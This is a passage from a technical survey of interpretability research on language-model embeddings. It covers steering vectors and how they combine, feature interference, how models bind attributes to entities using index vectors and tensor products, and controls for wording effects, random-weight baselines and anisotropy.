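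How well a vector worked depended heavily on the layer. Language vectors worked best in the earliest of the four layers and had almost no useful effect in the last, at any strength. Conciseness vectors generally worked best in the second. For the combined test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers therefore added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

They then asked 70 questions in English, scored the answers for language, brevity and relevance, and combined the three scores using a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Most target languages scored well in Qwen2.5-14B, and the combined vectors were least successful in Llama-3.1-8B. Their average scores were generally lower than those from an instruction to answer briefly in the target language. One answer the paper presents as a success, a very short German reply to a question about vaccination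 and herd immunity, contains grammatical errors and leaves out herd immunity.

The vectors for language and conciseness were close to perpendicular, though their cosine was slightly positive in later layers. Language combined more reliably with a third attribute, whose vector was closer to perpendicular to the language vector. Within each combination, adding a second vector tended to hurt most in languages whose cosines were further from zero. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest that vectors may need to be perpendicular to combine well, although they call this evidence preliminary.

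The positive cosine was larger for languages that the model splits into more tokens, so it may reflect text length instead of a shared direction for style. The researchers measured the cosine between vectors from the same layer, but added the two vectors in different layers. By layer 14, the model has already processed the language vector for eight layers. The results show that two edits can work together, which is useful in practice, but they don't cleanly test whether the vectors add within a single embedding.

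### Why overlapping vectors might interfere

Suppose a later layer measures each tag by taking the inner product of the embedding with that tag's vector. If two tags have vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 times the first vector to the embedding also raises the second tag's measurement by 3. If the vectors are perpendicular, the second tag's measurement doesn't change.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used this idea to derive a bound on an edit's side effects in a simplified linear model. The bound grows with the square of the edit's strength and with the average squared cosine between feature vectors. They then inserted a sparse autoencoder into the small open model Gemma 2 2B and trained it with a penalty on overlapping features. The features overlapped more without the penalty, so training without it doesn't seem to make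 features as perpendicular as they could be.

The penalty made edits more isolated without reducing the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. In one example, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix *aqua*. The model then called the person in the problem Aquaman and still calculated the right answer. Because they had retrained the model for this purpose, the results show that reducing overlap can help, but not how much overlap harms ordinary models.

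Tags can overlap without interfering with each other. In the earlier example of six verb forms, tense and the choice of verb overlapped in the first number, but a classifier could still read the tense by subtracting the second number from the first. If a model's later layers do something similar, they can separate two tags whose vectors are far from perpendicular. But the closer the vectors are in direction, the more the subtraction amplifies noise.

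### One direction with four effects

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges additive steering. In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction v and four strengths, such that adding v at each strength made a language model perform a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. This contradicts the common assumption that adding a longer vector produces more of the same property.

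In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steered the model well towards their own task. Their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task, so knowing what two vectors do separately isn't enough to predict what they do together.

Hewitt sees no reason to call other steering vectors more natural than these, which an optimiser found by searching for exactly these strange effects. An average of embeddings in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and vectors found by gradient descent usually steer better and damage the text less. An objection that these vectors are unnatural would need a precise definition of "natural" that excludes the counterexamples.

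This is a good reply if the goal is to control a model, since whatever vector works best is then the right choice, but it is less convincing as an argument about tag subspaces. The difference between two class means is defined by where the model places texts with each tag, independently of its effects. An optimiser chooses a vector for its effects alone, and the second number in the tiny network shows that such a vector need not correspond to any information the model stores.

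Two steering vectors can also have an unexpected combined effect when their effects on token scores add exactly. Suppose a model chooses among four next tokens by their scores, and two steering vectors change the scores as follows.

| Token | No vector | First vector | Second vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

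The first vector makes A the most likely token and the second makes B the most likely, but their sum makes C the most likely. Each change in the last column is exactly the sum of the changes from the two vectors. C becomes the most likely token because both vectors raise its score a little.

A single direction can have four effects for a similar reason. If adding it with strength α gives four tokens the scores 0, α − 1, 2α − 3 and 3α − 6, the tokens score highest in turn at strengths 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Non-linear layers probably contributed to Hewitt's results, which concern whole responses rather than single tokens. But the behaviour alone doesn't prove that the model's embeddings are non-additive.

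Hewitt's experiments show that a direction can steer a model towards a property without representing that property at every strength, and that two vectors that work separately can fail to combine. They don't show whether vectors from class means behave this way, or how often such effects would appear without a deliberate search. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and argues only that people who work on safety shouldn't rely on linearity without strong tests. A suitable test for a pair of tags would fix both vectors in advance, add them at several strengths in the same layer, and measure unrelated properties as well as the intended ones.

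### Predicting failures from angles

If overlapping vectors interfere, one might be able to predict which combinations a model will get wrong without testing them. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with two-step questions, such as what year the author of *1984* was born. It used only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately.

For each question, they ran the two parts through the model, took the embedding at the last token of each, and subtracted the average embedding of similar prompts. Without this subtraction, the angles mostly reflected differences between types of prompt. They then computed the absolute cosine between the two vectors. Their general measure, compositional interference, is the largest total overlap between any one vector and the others, divided by the number of vectors. For two vectors, it equals half the absolute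 cosine.

In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell as overlap increased, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions sorted by overlap. Results were similar for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Correlations between group averages are usually much stronger than those between individual questions, so this figure doesn't show that overlap can predict a particular error with confidence. Ranking individual questions by overlap still identified failures better than chance.

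The researchers found a similar pattern for facts in different languages. They took the embedding of an English question and measured its overlap with a subspace estimated from ordinary text in the target language. The model made more errors on questions with more overlap when asked them in that language. In three models, the measure beat the baseline for every language except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model learned many facts directly in Chinese, so it may not need to combine an English-like fact with a separate representation of the language.

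They also trained small transformers on artificial commands, such as *jump* or *walk* combined with *left* or *twice*. Here too, commands with more overlap led to more errors. The pattern remained after they controlled for command length and for how often the words occurred together in training.

The Kempner Institute's blog post *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) attributes these failures to interference between features. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because they never vary the overlap within a model while keeping everything else the same. Overlap could also be a symptom of another problem, such as the model having learned only a vague representation of both parts of a question. The method doesn't test additivity either, since it never compares the embedding of a combined question with the sum of its parts' embeddings. A more direct test would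 be to train copies of one model with different penalties on overlap, as Miller and colleagues did, and compare how often they answer the combined questions correctly.

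## Keeping tags attached to the right entity

In the tests of additivity so far, each text had at most one value from each tag set. A review was formal or informal, and positive or negative. "A red square and a blue circle" has two colours and two shapes, and a model also has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A plain sum of tag vectors can't solve it, because

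red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle.

The two scenes get the same vector, so no probe could recover from it which shape is red. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give similar pairs from other subjects, such as 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

One solution is to use different tag sets, such as "colour of the square" and "colour of the circle". The two scenes then have different tags, so their sums can differ. But this needs a separate vector for every pairing. With 1,000 nouns and 20 grammatical positions, there would be 20,000 vectors, and knowing the vector for *scientist* as a subject would give no information about the vector for *scientist* as an object.

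### Adding an index or multiplying by a role

A more efficient solution is to give each entity an index and add the same index to its attributes. Suppose a model has one embedding per word, with the first number representing colour, the second shape and the third the index.

| Word | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2) |
| blue | (−1, 0, 2) | (−1, 0, 1) |
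| square | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| circle | (0, −1, 2) | (0, −1, 2) |

The model finds the colour of the square by selecting the colour word whose third number matches the square's. This works only while the words keep separate embeddings. The four vectors in either column add up to (0, 0, 6), so summing them loses the pairing again.

The other remedy also works within a single vector. In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying the vector f for each item, which he called a filler, by a vector r for its role in the structure. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a table of each number in f multiplied by each number in r. Here the colours are the fillers and the shapes are the roles. Let red be (2, 1), blue (1, 3), square (1, 0) and circle (0, 1).

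| Scene | Plain sum | Sum of tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | (4, 5) | rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) |
| blue square, red circle | (4, 5) | rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) |

Multiplying the table for the first scene by the vector for "square" gives its first column, (2, 1), which is red. For the second scene, the same step gives (1, 3), which is blue. This operation, called unbinding, is linear. It is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, but if they aren't at right angles, one has to multiply by different vectors instead of the role vectors themselves.

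Tensor products also change how one should think about the interaction component. Writing f̄ and r̄ for the average filler and role, we can split each product into four terms, just as in the interaction decomposition:

f ⊗ r = f̄ ⊗ r̄ + (f − f̄) ⊗ r̄ + f̄ ⊗ (r − r̄) + (f − f̄) ⊗ (r − r̄).

When we add the embeddings of the two objects in a scene, the first three terms have the same total whichever shape is red. Only the last term, the interaction between colour and shape, differs. The interaction was an error in the additive model in earlier examples, but here it holds the information about which tags belong together.

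### Swapping index vectors

Feng and Steinhardt tested for an additive index in LLaMA-30B, using texts that place two people in the capitals of two countries. If the model adds index vectors, the embedding of a country is f(country) + b(1) when it comes first and f(country) + b(2) when it comes second. They averaged the embeddings of the first countries and of the second countries over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. The countries' own vectors cancel, which leaves b(2) − b(1), the difference between the two class means for the tag set {first, second}. They computed a separate difference for the names, because the index vectors for people may differ from those for countries.

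They then added the difference to the first country's embeddings and subtracted it from the second's. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now place each person in the other's country. The table shows how often it still gave the answer that matches the text, corrected for some answers being more likely in general.

| Index vectors swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
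|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries | 0% | 3% |
| names | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |
| countries, with random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |
| names, with random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing because swapping the index on both sides restores the original answers, with every person matched to the right country. This would not happen if the vectors merely pushed the model towards a particular answer. The averages also come from many different countries, so the index must be nearly the same vector for all of them, at least in the part that affects the model's answers.

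The index isn't simply a word's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position signals so that the two names, or the two countries, gradually moved past each other, the model's answers hardly changed.

They next tested whether only a few special vectors can serve as an index. In LLaMA-13B, they removed the difference between the two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance. Then they added one index vector to the first pair and another to the second, choosing both from a plane spanned by the differences they had measured in texts with three pairs. Accuracy was close to 50% when the two vectors were near each other and high when they were far apart. Vectors between and beyond the measured ones also worked, even those with negative coefficients.

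This suggests that the model compares indices by distance within a continuous subspace. In contrast, the points between two days on the circle of weekdays had no apparent meaning. But the experiment shows only which vectors the model can use as an index, and the model may normally produce just a few of them.

Index vectors also transfer between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the index vectors with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own vectors, 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, 47% with vectors from short biographies, and 31%, about chance, with random vectors. The swaps worked better in larger models, but the researchers found a question-answering task in which the model binds attributes differently.

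### An index for order

With only two or three pairs, it is hard to see how the indices are arranged. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* used seven, in texts such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by a question about one box. The researchers took the embedding of the box's letter in the question from 1,000 such texts and looked for the directions along which these embeddings varied most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the embeddings' positions along the first direction followed the order in which the text mentioned the boxes.

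They then moved the embedding of the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the box contained coffee, and the next six items were a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. After one to six steps, the model answered *stone*, *map*, *map*, *string*, *watch* and *meat*. It repeated *map* instead of answering *coat*, perhaps because each place in the order covers a range of values rather than a single point. Across six types of relation, moving *n* steps gave the largest boost to the answer roughly *n* places further along.

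Token position could explain this result, since later boxes are also further into the text. To rule this out, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths at the start, which moved every box later in the text without changing the order of the boxes. The coordinate along the main direction was strongly correlated with order and almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler.

Another control used texts that don't connect the objects to the boxes, such as ones where they are "scattered around". The coordinates of the objects and boxes still followed the same order. The subspace therefore seems to record which item came first, second or third. The model can use matching order to find what is in a box, but an object and a box can match even when the text doesn't put the object in the box.

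Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models from scratch to study where such an index comes from. The models had the same design as the smallest GPT-2. Each prompt contained two entity-attribute pairs made of arbitrary tokens, then repeated one of the entities, as in *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob*, and the model had to answer with that entity's attribute. Li and Webb averaged the final-position embeddings separately for prompts that asked about the first entity and prompts that asked about the second. In new prompts, they subtracted one average and added the other, then counted how often the model switched to the other entity's attribute.

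They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half, and the model switched every time. The difference between the two averages therefore works for entities that weren't used to estimate it, as we would expect if the index and the entity's identity add. However, the swap is made at the question, where the model may already have selected the relevant pair, so it is weaker evidence about how the model marks entities when it first processes them.

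How often answers switched depended on the training data. Only 23% switched with a vocabulary of five tokens, but the rate was at or near 100% for all larger vocabularies. The rate was 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Part of this drop may come from the test, because Li and Webb measured switches in these experiments on prompts that reversed the tokens' roles.

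A network without attention also switched every time. It has no separate embedding for each word, so the researchers had to add the difference to the vector for the whole input. This makes it less clear that the network attaches an index to individual entities.

### When an entity's tags change

These texts describe a fixed situation, but *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts in which the situation changes. Seven boxes hold objects, and the text then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model then has to list the contents of one box. Most of the experiments used CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama trained on computer code.

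The model seems to gather a box's contents only once the question identifies that box, rather than keeping track of every box. Linear probes on the embedding of the question's last word predicted with about 90% accuracy (chance is 50%) whether an object was in the box being asked about. But probes that predicted each mentioned object's location, regardless of which box the question concerned, scored below 30% (chance is about 12%).

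To study removal, Tang and colleagues trained probes for a tag with three values: an object doesn't exist in a box, exists there, or has left it. In the early layers, the probes could read the tag at both the object's name and the box number. When the researchers erased the directions the probes used, the model listed the removed object again if the erasure was at the object's name, but erasure at the box number had no effect on removed objects.

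The failure at the box number is weak evidence on its own, because the experiments on BERT showed that erasing a probe's directions can leave much of a tag behind. But reversing the tag at the box number didn't work either. The researchers concluded that the model marks the object itself as removed, not the object in a particular box. The original test would not reveal this, because no object appears in two boxes. They wrote 300 texts for each of three new situations where marking the object itself would cause mistakes.

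| Situation | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Same, Llama-3.1-70B | Mistakes fixed by erasing the tag, 13B | Same, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the hat is in Box 3, but the instruction removes a hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and one leaves Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| the peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

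The smaller model made the predicted mistakes in more than half of the texts in every situation. It has the right tag but attaches it to the object instead of to the object and box together, which is a failure of binding. The researchers predicted these mistakes from the embeddings, which makes their explanation much more credible.

The repairs are harder to judge because the percentages come from whichever layer worked best, and the 50% in the last row is based on about three mistakes. Erasing the tag also can't help a model determine whether the peach left before or after it arrived, which may be why the third situation was the hardest to repair in the smaller model.

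Order and removal tags are probably only part of how models bind. According to Tang and colleagues, other researchers found in 2025 that models combine at least three binding mechanisms, in proportions that vary with context.

### Two objects in one vector

An index added to each word can't help a model that has to fit a whole scene into one vector, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions. CLIP often fails to choose correctly between "a red square and a blue circle" and the same caption with the colours swapped, although probes can read the correct pairing from its image vectors and its text vectors separately.

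Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for the pairing in scenes with two objects. They computed a vector for each object, such as a red square, by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. They then added the vectors of the two objects in each scene and measured how much of the variance between scenes these sums explain. In a second version, each object has one vector for when it comes first and another for when it comes second. For comparison, they approximated the scene embeddings using single-tag vectors, such as those for "red" and "square".

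| Encoder | Sum of object vectors | Same, with separate vectors for first and second | Sum of single-tag vectors, first and second separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| untrained, text | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| CLIP, images | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| untrained, images | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Completely random vectors scored only 0.01, so the untrained encoder is the more demanding baseline. Its design alone makes embeddings of scenes partly additive.

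Most of the variance in CLIP's embeddings comes from which colours and shapes are present, but a list of these doesn't specify which colour goes with which shape. The evidence for object vectors is how much the second-to-last column improves on the last. For CLIP's text encoder, the improvement is only 0.08, but that is half of what the single tags leave unexplained. For the untrained text encoder, it is about 30% of what they leave unexplained. For images, the shares are about 45% with training and 29% without. Training therefore seems to strengthen the object vectors, but by less than the comparison between 0.92 and 0.69 suggests.

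The researchers also edited scene embeddings by subtracting the vector of one object and adding that of another with a different colour or shape. They then checked whether the nearest real embedding was that of the intended scene. For text, it was 99% of the time, and 96% when they estimated the object vectors from captions that mention just one object. These results show where scenes lie in the space, but not that CLIP uses the object vectors to match images with captions.

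To find out which components carry which information, Uselis and colleagues subtracted either the single-tag vectors or the object vectors from each scene's embedding and trained new linear probes on what was left. As controls, they swapped the labels so that they subtracted the vectors of other tags or objects. The results for text were as follows.

| What they subtracted | CLIP, tags recognised | CLIP, objects recognised | Untrained, tags recognised | Untrained, objects recognised |
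|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| single-tag vectors | 6% | 99% | 2% | 26% |
| object vectors | 5% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| vectors of other tags | 92% | 99% | 87% | 68% |
| vectors of other objects | 96% | 100% | 83% | 93% |

In the second row, a linear probe can recognise a red square but not the colour red. After the subtraction, the remainders of all red objects average to about zero, so red no longer has a direction of its own, although each red object still does. The interaction component still contains the pairing of tags, so a lookup table from objects to colours could recover the colour.

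The sharp falls are less informative about CLIP than they seem. Subtracting an object's average from every scene that contains it leaves all the objects with nearly the same average, and a linear probe can't distinguish classes with the same average. This explains why the untrained encoder shows the same falls.

The controls show that subtracting arbitrary vectors of that kind isn't enough to cause these effects. But the controls may also make objects easier to recognise. If they subtract the same wrong vector for every red square, the subtraction itself marks the scene as containing a red square. This would explain why object recognition in the untrained encoder rose from 60% to 93%.

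If CLIP has object vectors, something else must explain why it has trouble matching images with captions. Uselis and colleagues argue that it builds these vectors irregularly. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its tags, then tested them on scenes containing only new objects. When the training data covered more than 30% of the objects, a probe could recognise the individual tags in the predicted embeddings over 80% of the time. For image embeddings, it never recognised the objects more than 20% of the time. CLIP's vector for a red square apparently doesn't follow from its vectors for other red things and other squares, so its two encoders share no rule that would make their embeddings of unfamiliar objects match.

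They also showed that this limitation is avoidable. They trained pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, one to embed scenes and the other to embed descriptions of objects or single tags. With enough variety in the training data, the models recognised new objects almost perfectly. With 400 possible objects, the training data had to include about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough in most settings, though with 125,000 the jump to near-perfect recognition came between 30% and 40%.

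The researchers then compared formulas for predicting these models' embeddings from the tags. A sum of single-tag vectors recovered the tags of new scenes but not the objects. Adding a second term, which multiplies the vectors of an object's tags entry by entry, made the objects recoverable too. Across about 500 models, those that handled new objects better also had embeddings that fitted a multiplicative formula better. The same formula recovered almost no objects from CLIP.

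This is compatible with the theorem by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh that generalisation requires additive embeddings, because that theorem is about recognising one tag at a time, such as whether an object is red. Recognising which tags belong to the same object is a different task, and a model can do both if it adds a product to the sum.

However, the formula that worked best doesn't fit the description in terms of object vectors, because it multiplied the tag vectors of both objects together, and that product isn't in general a sum of one vector per object. The models that generalise may therefore combine objects differently from CLIP.

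### Fitting tensor products to language models

Two papers from August 2026 fitted tensor products directly to embeddings. Both use the formula

embedding ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + c,

where W is a matrix that converts the table of products into a vector of the right size and c is a constant vector. The researchers specify which fillers and roles each text contains, and training finds the vectors, the matrix and the constant that give the smallest squared error.

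Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, started with small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers. The numbers were the fillers, and their positions were the roles. The formula explained 94% of the variance on average. When the researchers replaced the network's own vector with the formula's, the network still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time.

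They then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with the subject, verb and object as roles. The formula explained more than 90% of the variance in the embeddings from three models designed to embed sentences. It explained more than 60% in three ordinary language models, where they used the embedding at the full stop.

These values are high, since an additive model would explain about 0.5% of the variance in random vectors on a full grid of 77 subjects, 5 verbs and 77 objects. But the fit alone is little evidence for tensor products. Each sentence has exactly one subject, one verb and one object, so a plain sum with separate vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" could fit equally well. A tensor product also requires those two vectors to share the same filler. Zhang and McCoy give some evidence that they do. They used one set of filler vectors to construct probes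 for both the subject and the object, and these performed about as well as probes trained for each.

McCoy and colleagues tested further whether a network can use the approximations, with a method they call DISCOVER. They first trained four kinds of small network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks produced the correct output from the approximations more than 99% of the time in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% of the time in the other.

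As a baseline, they gave every letter the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum. This worked poorly on all three tasks, but it worked well for networks they trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Adding roles didn't always help, since a scheme with 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours did worse than the scheme with 21 positions.

McCoy and colleagues approximated the embedding of the full stop after a list or sentence in seven language models. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the real embedding, then gave it the approximation instead. It reconstructed every simple sentence correctly.

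For more complicated sentences, the approximations often worked better than the real embeddings. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 71% with the real embeddings and 96% with the approximations. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has an imprecise version of the structure, which the formula makes precise. That may be right, but the formula also receives the correct words and their positions as input, so it can supply information that the real embedding has lost.

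A test on GPT-OSS itself does not use the separate network. The researchers gave the model problems in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and in every layer replaced its embeddings of the variable parts of each problem. On all six tasks, its average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

This worked best when each word's embedding contained that word and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". The scheme relies on the researchers' detailed analysis of each problem. A good result therefore shows that the model can work from such structure, but it is weaker evidence of how much of that structure the model would have found on its own.

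They also changed individual parts. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", they subtracted the product of *polite* and its old role and added the product of *polite* and its new role. The model then behaved as if its input had been the second sentence. About 90% of edits succeeded across 31 types. When they edited only the word concerned and not the words after it, replacing a word still worked nearly as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. Information about a text's structure seems to be more spread out over the text than information about which words it contains.

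None of this rules out a separate vector for each pair, because the formula can also fit such vectors if the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when fitting it. For example, the letter C might never appear in third place. If the model had an unrelated vector for each pair, the formula could not predict the missing ones. At best, one could place the familiar items and guess the order of the rest, which would succeed one time in six with three new pairs. The formula did clearly better than this for almost all the small networks, for the full stops in all seven language models, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

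Even this doesn't single out tensor products, because the formula also covers entry-by-entry multiplication and several other schemes. It covers an additive index too, if an embedding holds only one pair. Appending a 1 to both the filler and the role gives a tensor product that contains a copy of each original vector, and W can then add the copies. For single words, a good fit is therefore compatible with the index vectors that Feng and Steinhardt found. The results for full stops are better evidence of multiplication, because those embeddings hold several pairs at once, and an additive index wouldn't preserve which item has which role.

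## Ruling out artefacts of wording, chance and coordinates

A formula can fit a model's embeddings well for reasons that have little to do with tags. The texts may share words, all the embeddings may point in nearly the same direction, two labels may be correlated, or the right angles may come from the choice of coordinates.

### Structure that comes from the words

An average of word vectors is additive by construction, as is SBERT's input layer. Replacing *red* with *blue* changes the averages for "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a red house" by the same amount, whatever the words mean.

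An untrained transformer can behave similarly, because even random layers pass on and mix the word vectors. Trager and colleagues (2023) examined this by plotting small grids of phrases using CLIP's text encoder, first with its trained weights and then with random ones. They write each embedding as a sum of "ideal words", their name for the mean and single-tag vectors of the interaction decomposition.

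| Phrases | Repeated words | Trained encoder | Untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| *red*, *blue*, *pink* with *car*, *house* | yes | roughly additive | roughly additive |
| *big*, *small* with *cat*, *dog* and *eating*, *drinking* | yes | roughly additive | roughly additive |
| "a photo of a", "a picture of a" with *place*, *object*, *person* | yes | roughly additive | roughly additive |
| *king*, *queen*, *man*, *woman*, *boy*, *girl* | no | roughly additive | no visible structure |
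| countries and capitals | no | roughly additive | no visible structure |

The first three grids are therefore weak evidence that training made the encoder additive, and the last two are better evidence. Training did change the third grid. In the trained encoder, but not the untrained one, the step from *photo* to *picture* was short compared with the others, as one would expect of near-synonyms. Additivity was weaker in grids with idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple", whose meaning doesn't come from their words.

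The paper's numbers are harder to use because the untrained encoder's embeddings are much closer together. The average squared distance between two embeddings was 0.10 before training and 0.78 after. The additive model's average squared error on MIT-States was also lower for the untrained encoder, at 0.04 compared with 0.23 for the trained one. But as a fraction of the average squared distance, the error was higher for the untrained encoder, at 0.40 compared with 0.29.

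For the shoe dataset, the ratios were 0.71 and 0.28. A ratio of 0.71 should be impossible, because predicting the overall mean for every phrase is already an additive model and gives a ratio of about 0.5. At least one of the published numbers must measure something slightly different from its description, so the contrast between the plots is the more reliable evidence.

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found a similar effect of wording with compound nouns. The embeddings of invented compounds such as *zoodough* were as easy to predict from their parts (*zoo* and *dough*) as those of real compounds. The paper attributes this to the architecture rather than the training data, but a trained model could also have learned a general rule for compounds and applied it to new ones. Repeating the test on a model with random weights would separate the two explanations.

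The best way to rule out shared wording is to express each tag in many ways without naming it. "He slammed down the phone" and "I want my money back today" can both convey anger. If the texts used to estimate the anger vector and those used to test it share only common words such as *the*, repeated words can't explain a success. The input vectors of related words may still be similar, so one should also run the test on a plain average of those input vectors to see what the layers add.

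When a tag's name has to appear in the input, researchers can measure how much the wording alone explains. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral-7B descriptions of 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and tested whether groups that answer American opinion surveys similarly also have similar embeddings. A small sentence encoder that received only the descriptions produced distances that correlated with the survey at 0.21 to 0.64, depending on the type of group. After Robbani controlled for these distances, the output of one attention head (one of the parallel components of an attention layer) still correlated with the survey at 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six types. For the sixth, combinations of race and religion, the correlation was 0.23 and not significant.

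Prompt wording can also hide structure. For race and religion, the best layer's embeddings correlated with the survey at only 0.07 when Robbani used one prompt, but at 0.27 when Robbani averaged them over four differently worded prompts.

### What random weights can achieve

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They deliberately ran many statistical tests without correcting for chance, and found areas that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for language models, which is to run the whole analysis on a network that can't have learned the structure and see whether the analysis still finds some.

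The procedure is to make B copies of the network with random weights, repeat the analysis on each, and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. The paper used 100 copies in three experiments with linear probes.

| What the probe predicts | Model | What was random | Layers that beat the random copies |
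|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all weights | none |
| part of speech | BERT | all weights | the middle ones |
| latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | the layers, but not the token vectors | clearest in the final ones |

All of BERT's layers predicted sentiment much better than guessing. But random token vectors differ from one word to the next, so their average contains information about which words a review uses, and a probe can learn that *awful* tends to appear in negative reviews. Because BERT didn't beat random copies, the probe's accuracy on 1,000 sentences isn't evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT, though this doesn't mean that BERT lacks that information.

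The third experiment used a different baseline, with trained token vectors and random layers, because it measured what the layers add to the token vectors. A probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Randomising the token vectors too would have tested whether any part of the model had learned geography. Researchers should therefore report which weights they randomised.

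### A large offset in every embedding

The embeddings in a layer often share a large vector, μ, regardless of the text. Suppose μ is (10, 0, 0) and two texts differ from it in opposite ways, with embeddings (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting μ from both (centring) gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of −1.

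More generally, suppose two unrelated embeddings differ from μ in directions at right angles to μ and to each other, and each difference is r times as long as μ. Their cosine is

1 / (1 + r²).

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this ratio for the average embeddings of different words in GPT-2. It was around 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last layer, which would give cosines of about 0.61 and 0.92 between unrelated words.

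Newer models can have an even larger offset. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs of embeddings in Qwen3-8B, which is the value the formula gives when r is 0.1. This concentration of embeddings around a few directions is called anisotropy. Unembedding vectors have an offset too. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.518 between these vectors and their mean, so two otherwise unrelated unembedding vectors would have a cosine of about 0.27.

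Centring embeddings can greatly change a result. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), the cosine between average embeddings from successive runs fell from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39 after centring. Most of the apparent similarity came from the offset that centring removes.

One can also correct the cosine directly. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used the average cosine m between unrelated questions, which exceeded 0.90 in several Qwen models, as a baseline. Under the assumptions above, subtracting m from a raw cosine and dividing the result by 1 − m gives the same answer as centring. If the centred vectors have cosine c, the raw cosine is (1 + r²c)/(1 + r²) and m is 1/(1 + r²), so the corrected value is c. Real embeddings don't all lie at the same distance from μ, so centring is usually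 safer.

LEACE, the interaction decomposition and steps between class means don't need this correction, because they use differences, in which μ cancels. The problem affects studies that compare raw embeddings by cosine similarity, such as the sentence experiments with Llama-2.

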